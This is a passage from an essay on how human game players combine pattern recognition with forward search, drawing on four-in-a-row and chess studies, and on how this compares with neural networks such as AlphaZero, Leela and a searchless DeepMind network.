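Thirty people then played five sessions against computer opponents. Their ratings rose by 90 points, give or take 26. In the model, deeper planning accounts for 36 points of this and overlooking fewer patterns accounts for 46. The accuracy of their position scores did not improve, and its contribution was about −7 points. Planning depth, which is the length of the model's principal variation, increased by about one move. Van Opheusden and colleagues found a similar increase among 1,000 users of a mobile app over their first 100 games. The app users also got better at scoring positions, perhaps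 because they started out worse at it.

The absolute depths are less certain than the increase. The model's estimates are four to six moves, more than players report, and they are lower when the model can stop searching early. Deeper planning doesn't always improve play. In another experiment, people planned further ahead with 20 seconds per move than with 5, but played no better. Judging by the model, they also overlooked more patterns, which canceled the benefit.

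These players were also far less experienced than chess masters, having played only about 100 games. Their results show that planning improves early in learning, which is consistent with the finding that it differs less among strong chess players. Saariluoma's results, which Gobet summarizes, suggest that search can decrease among the strongest players. In tactical positions, masters rated around 2200 examined 52 positions on average, while an international master and a grandmaster examined 23.

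Recognition may make deeper planning possible. In a memory test, better four-in-a-row players were more accurate at reconstructing exactly the patterns that the model uses to score positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that seeing these patterns more clearly lets experts evaluate more positions in the same time. Gobet and Simon had made a related argument about chess in their reply to Holding, *Pattern recognition makes search possible* (1998).

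### Intuition compared with a forward pass

The evidence suggests that human experts choose moves much as AlphaZero does, using recognition to find candidate moves and search to check them. The way people learn to recognize good moves also resembles amortization. Chase and Simon wrote that after years of practice, players immediately perceive what they once had to work out by slow, conscious reasoning.

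The comparison is weaker for a network that plays without search, because it can't spend longer on a hard position than on an easy one. Human players often did so in the games that Russek and colleagues analyzed. A network might signal its own uncertainty, but using that signal to examine the position further would be explicit search.

Human intuition differs from a single forward pass. Even in a five-second memory test, a player's eyes move around the board and each glance can guide the next, whereas a forward pass takes in the position only once. A forward pass may also involve more calculation than "intuition" suggests, since Leela's network represents specific future moves. Because neither a fast human move nor a forward pass relies purely on recognition, we cannot use a blitz result to determine what share of a network's strength comes from recognizing patterns.

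The largest difference is in experience. *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience to Become a Chess Master* (Chang and Lane, 2018) cites Simon and Chase's estimate that a master needs 10,000 to 50,000 hours of practice. The actual range is wide, and one player in a study the paper cites became a master after 3,000 hours. Someone who saw a new position every ten seconds for 50,000 hours would see 18 million positions, while DeepMind's network trained on about 530 million. People need far fewer examples, partly because they can calculate, read explanations and think about their mistakes while they learn.

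Human limits are therefore a poor guide to what a network can achieve without search. DeepMind's network has a higher Lichess blitz rating than most grandmasters, even though grandmasters can calculate at critical moments.
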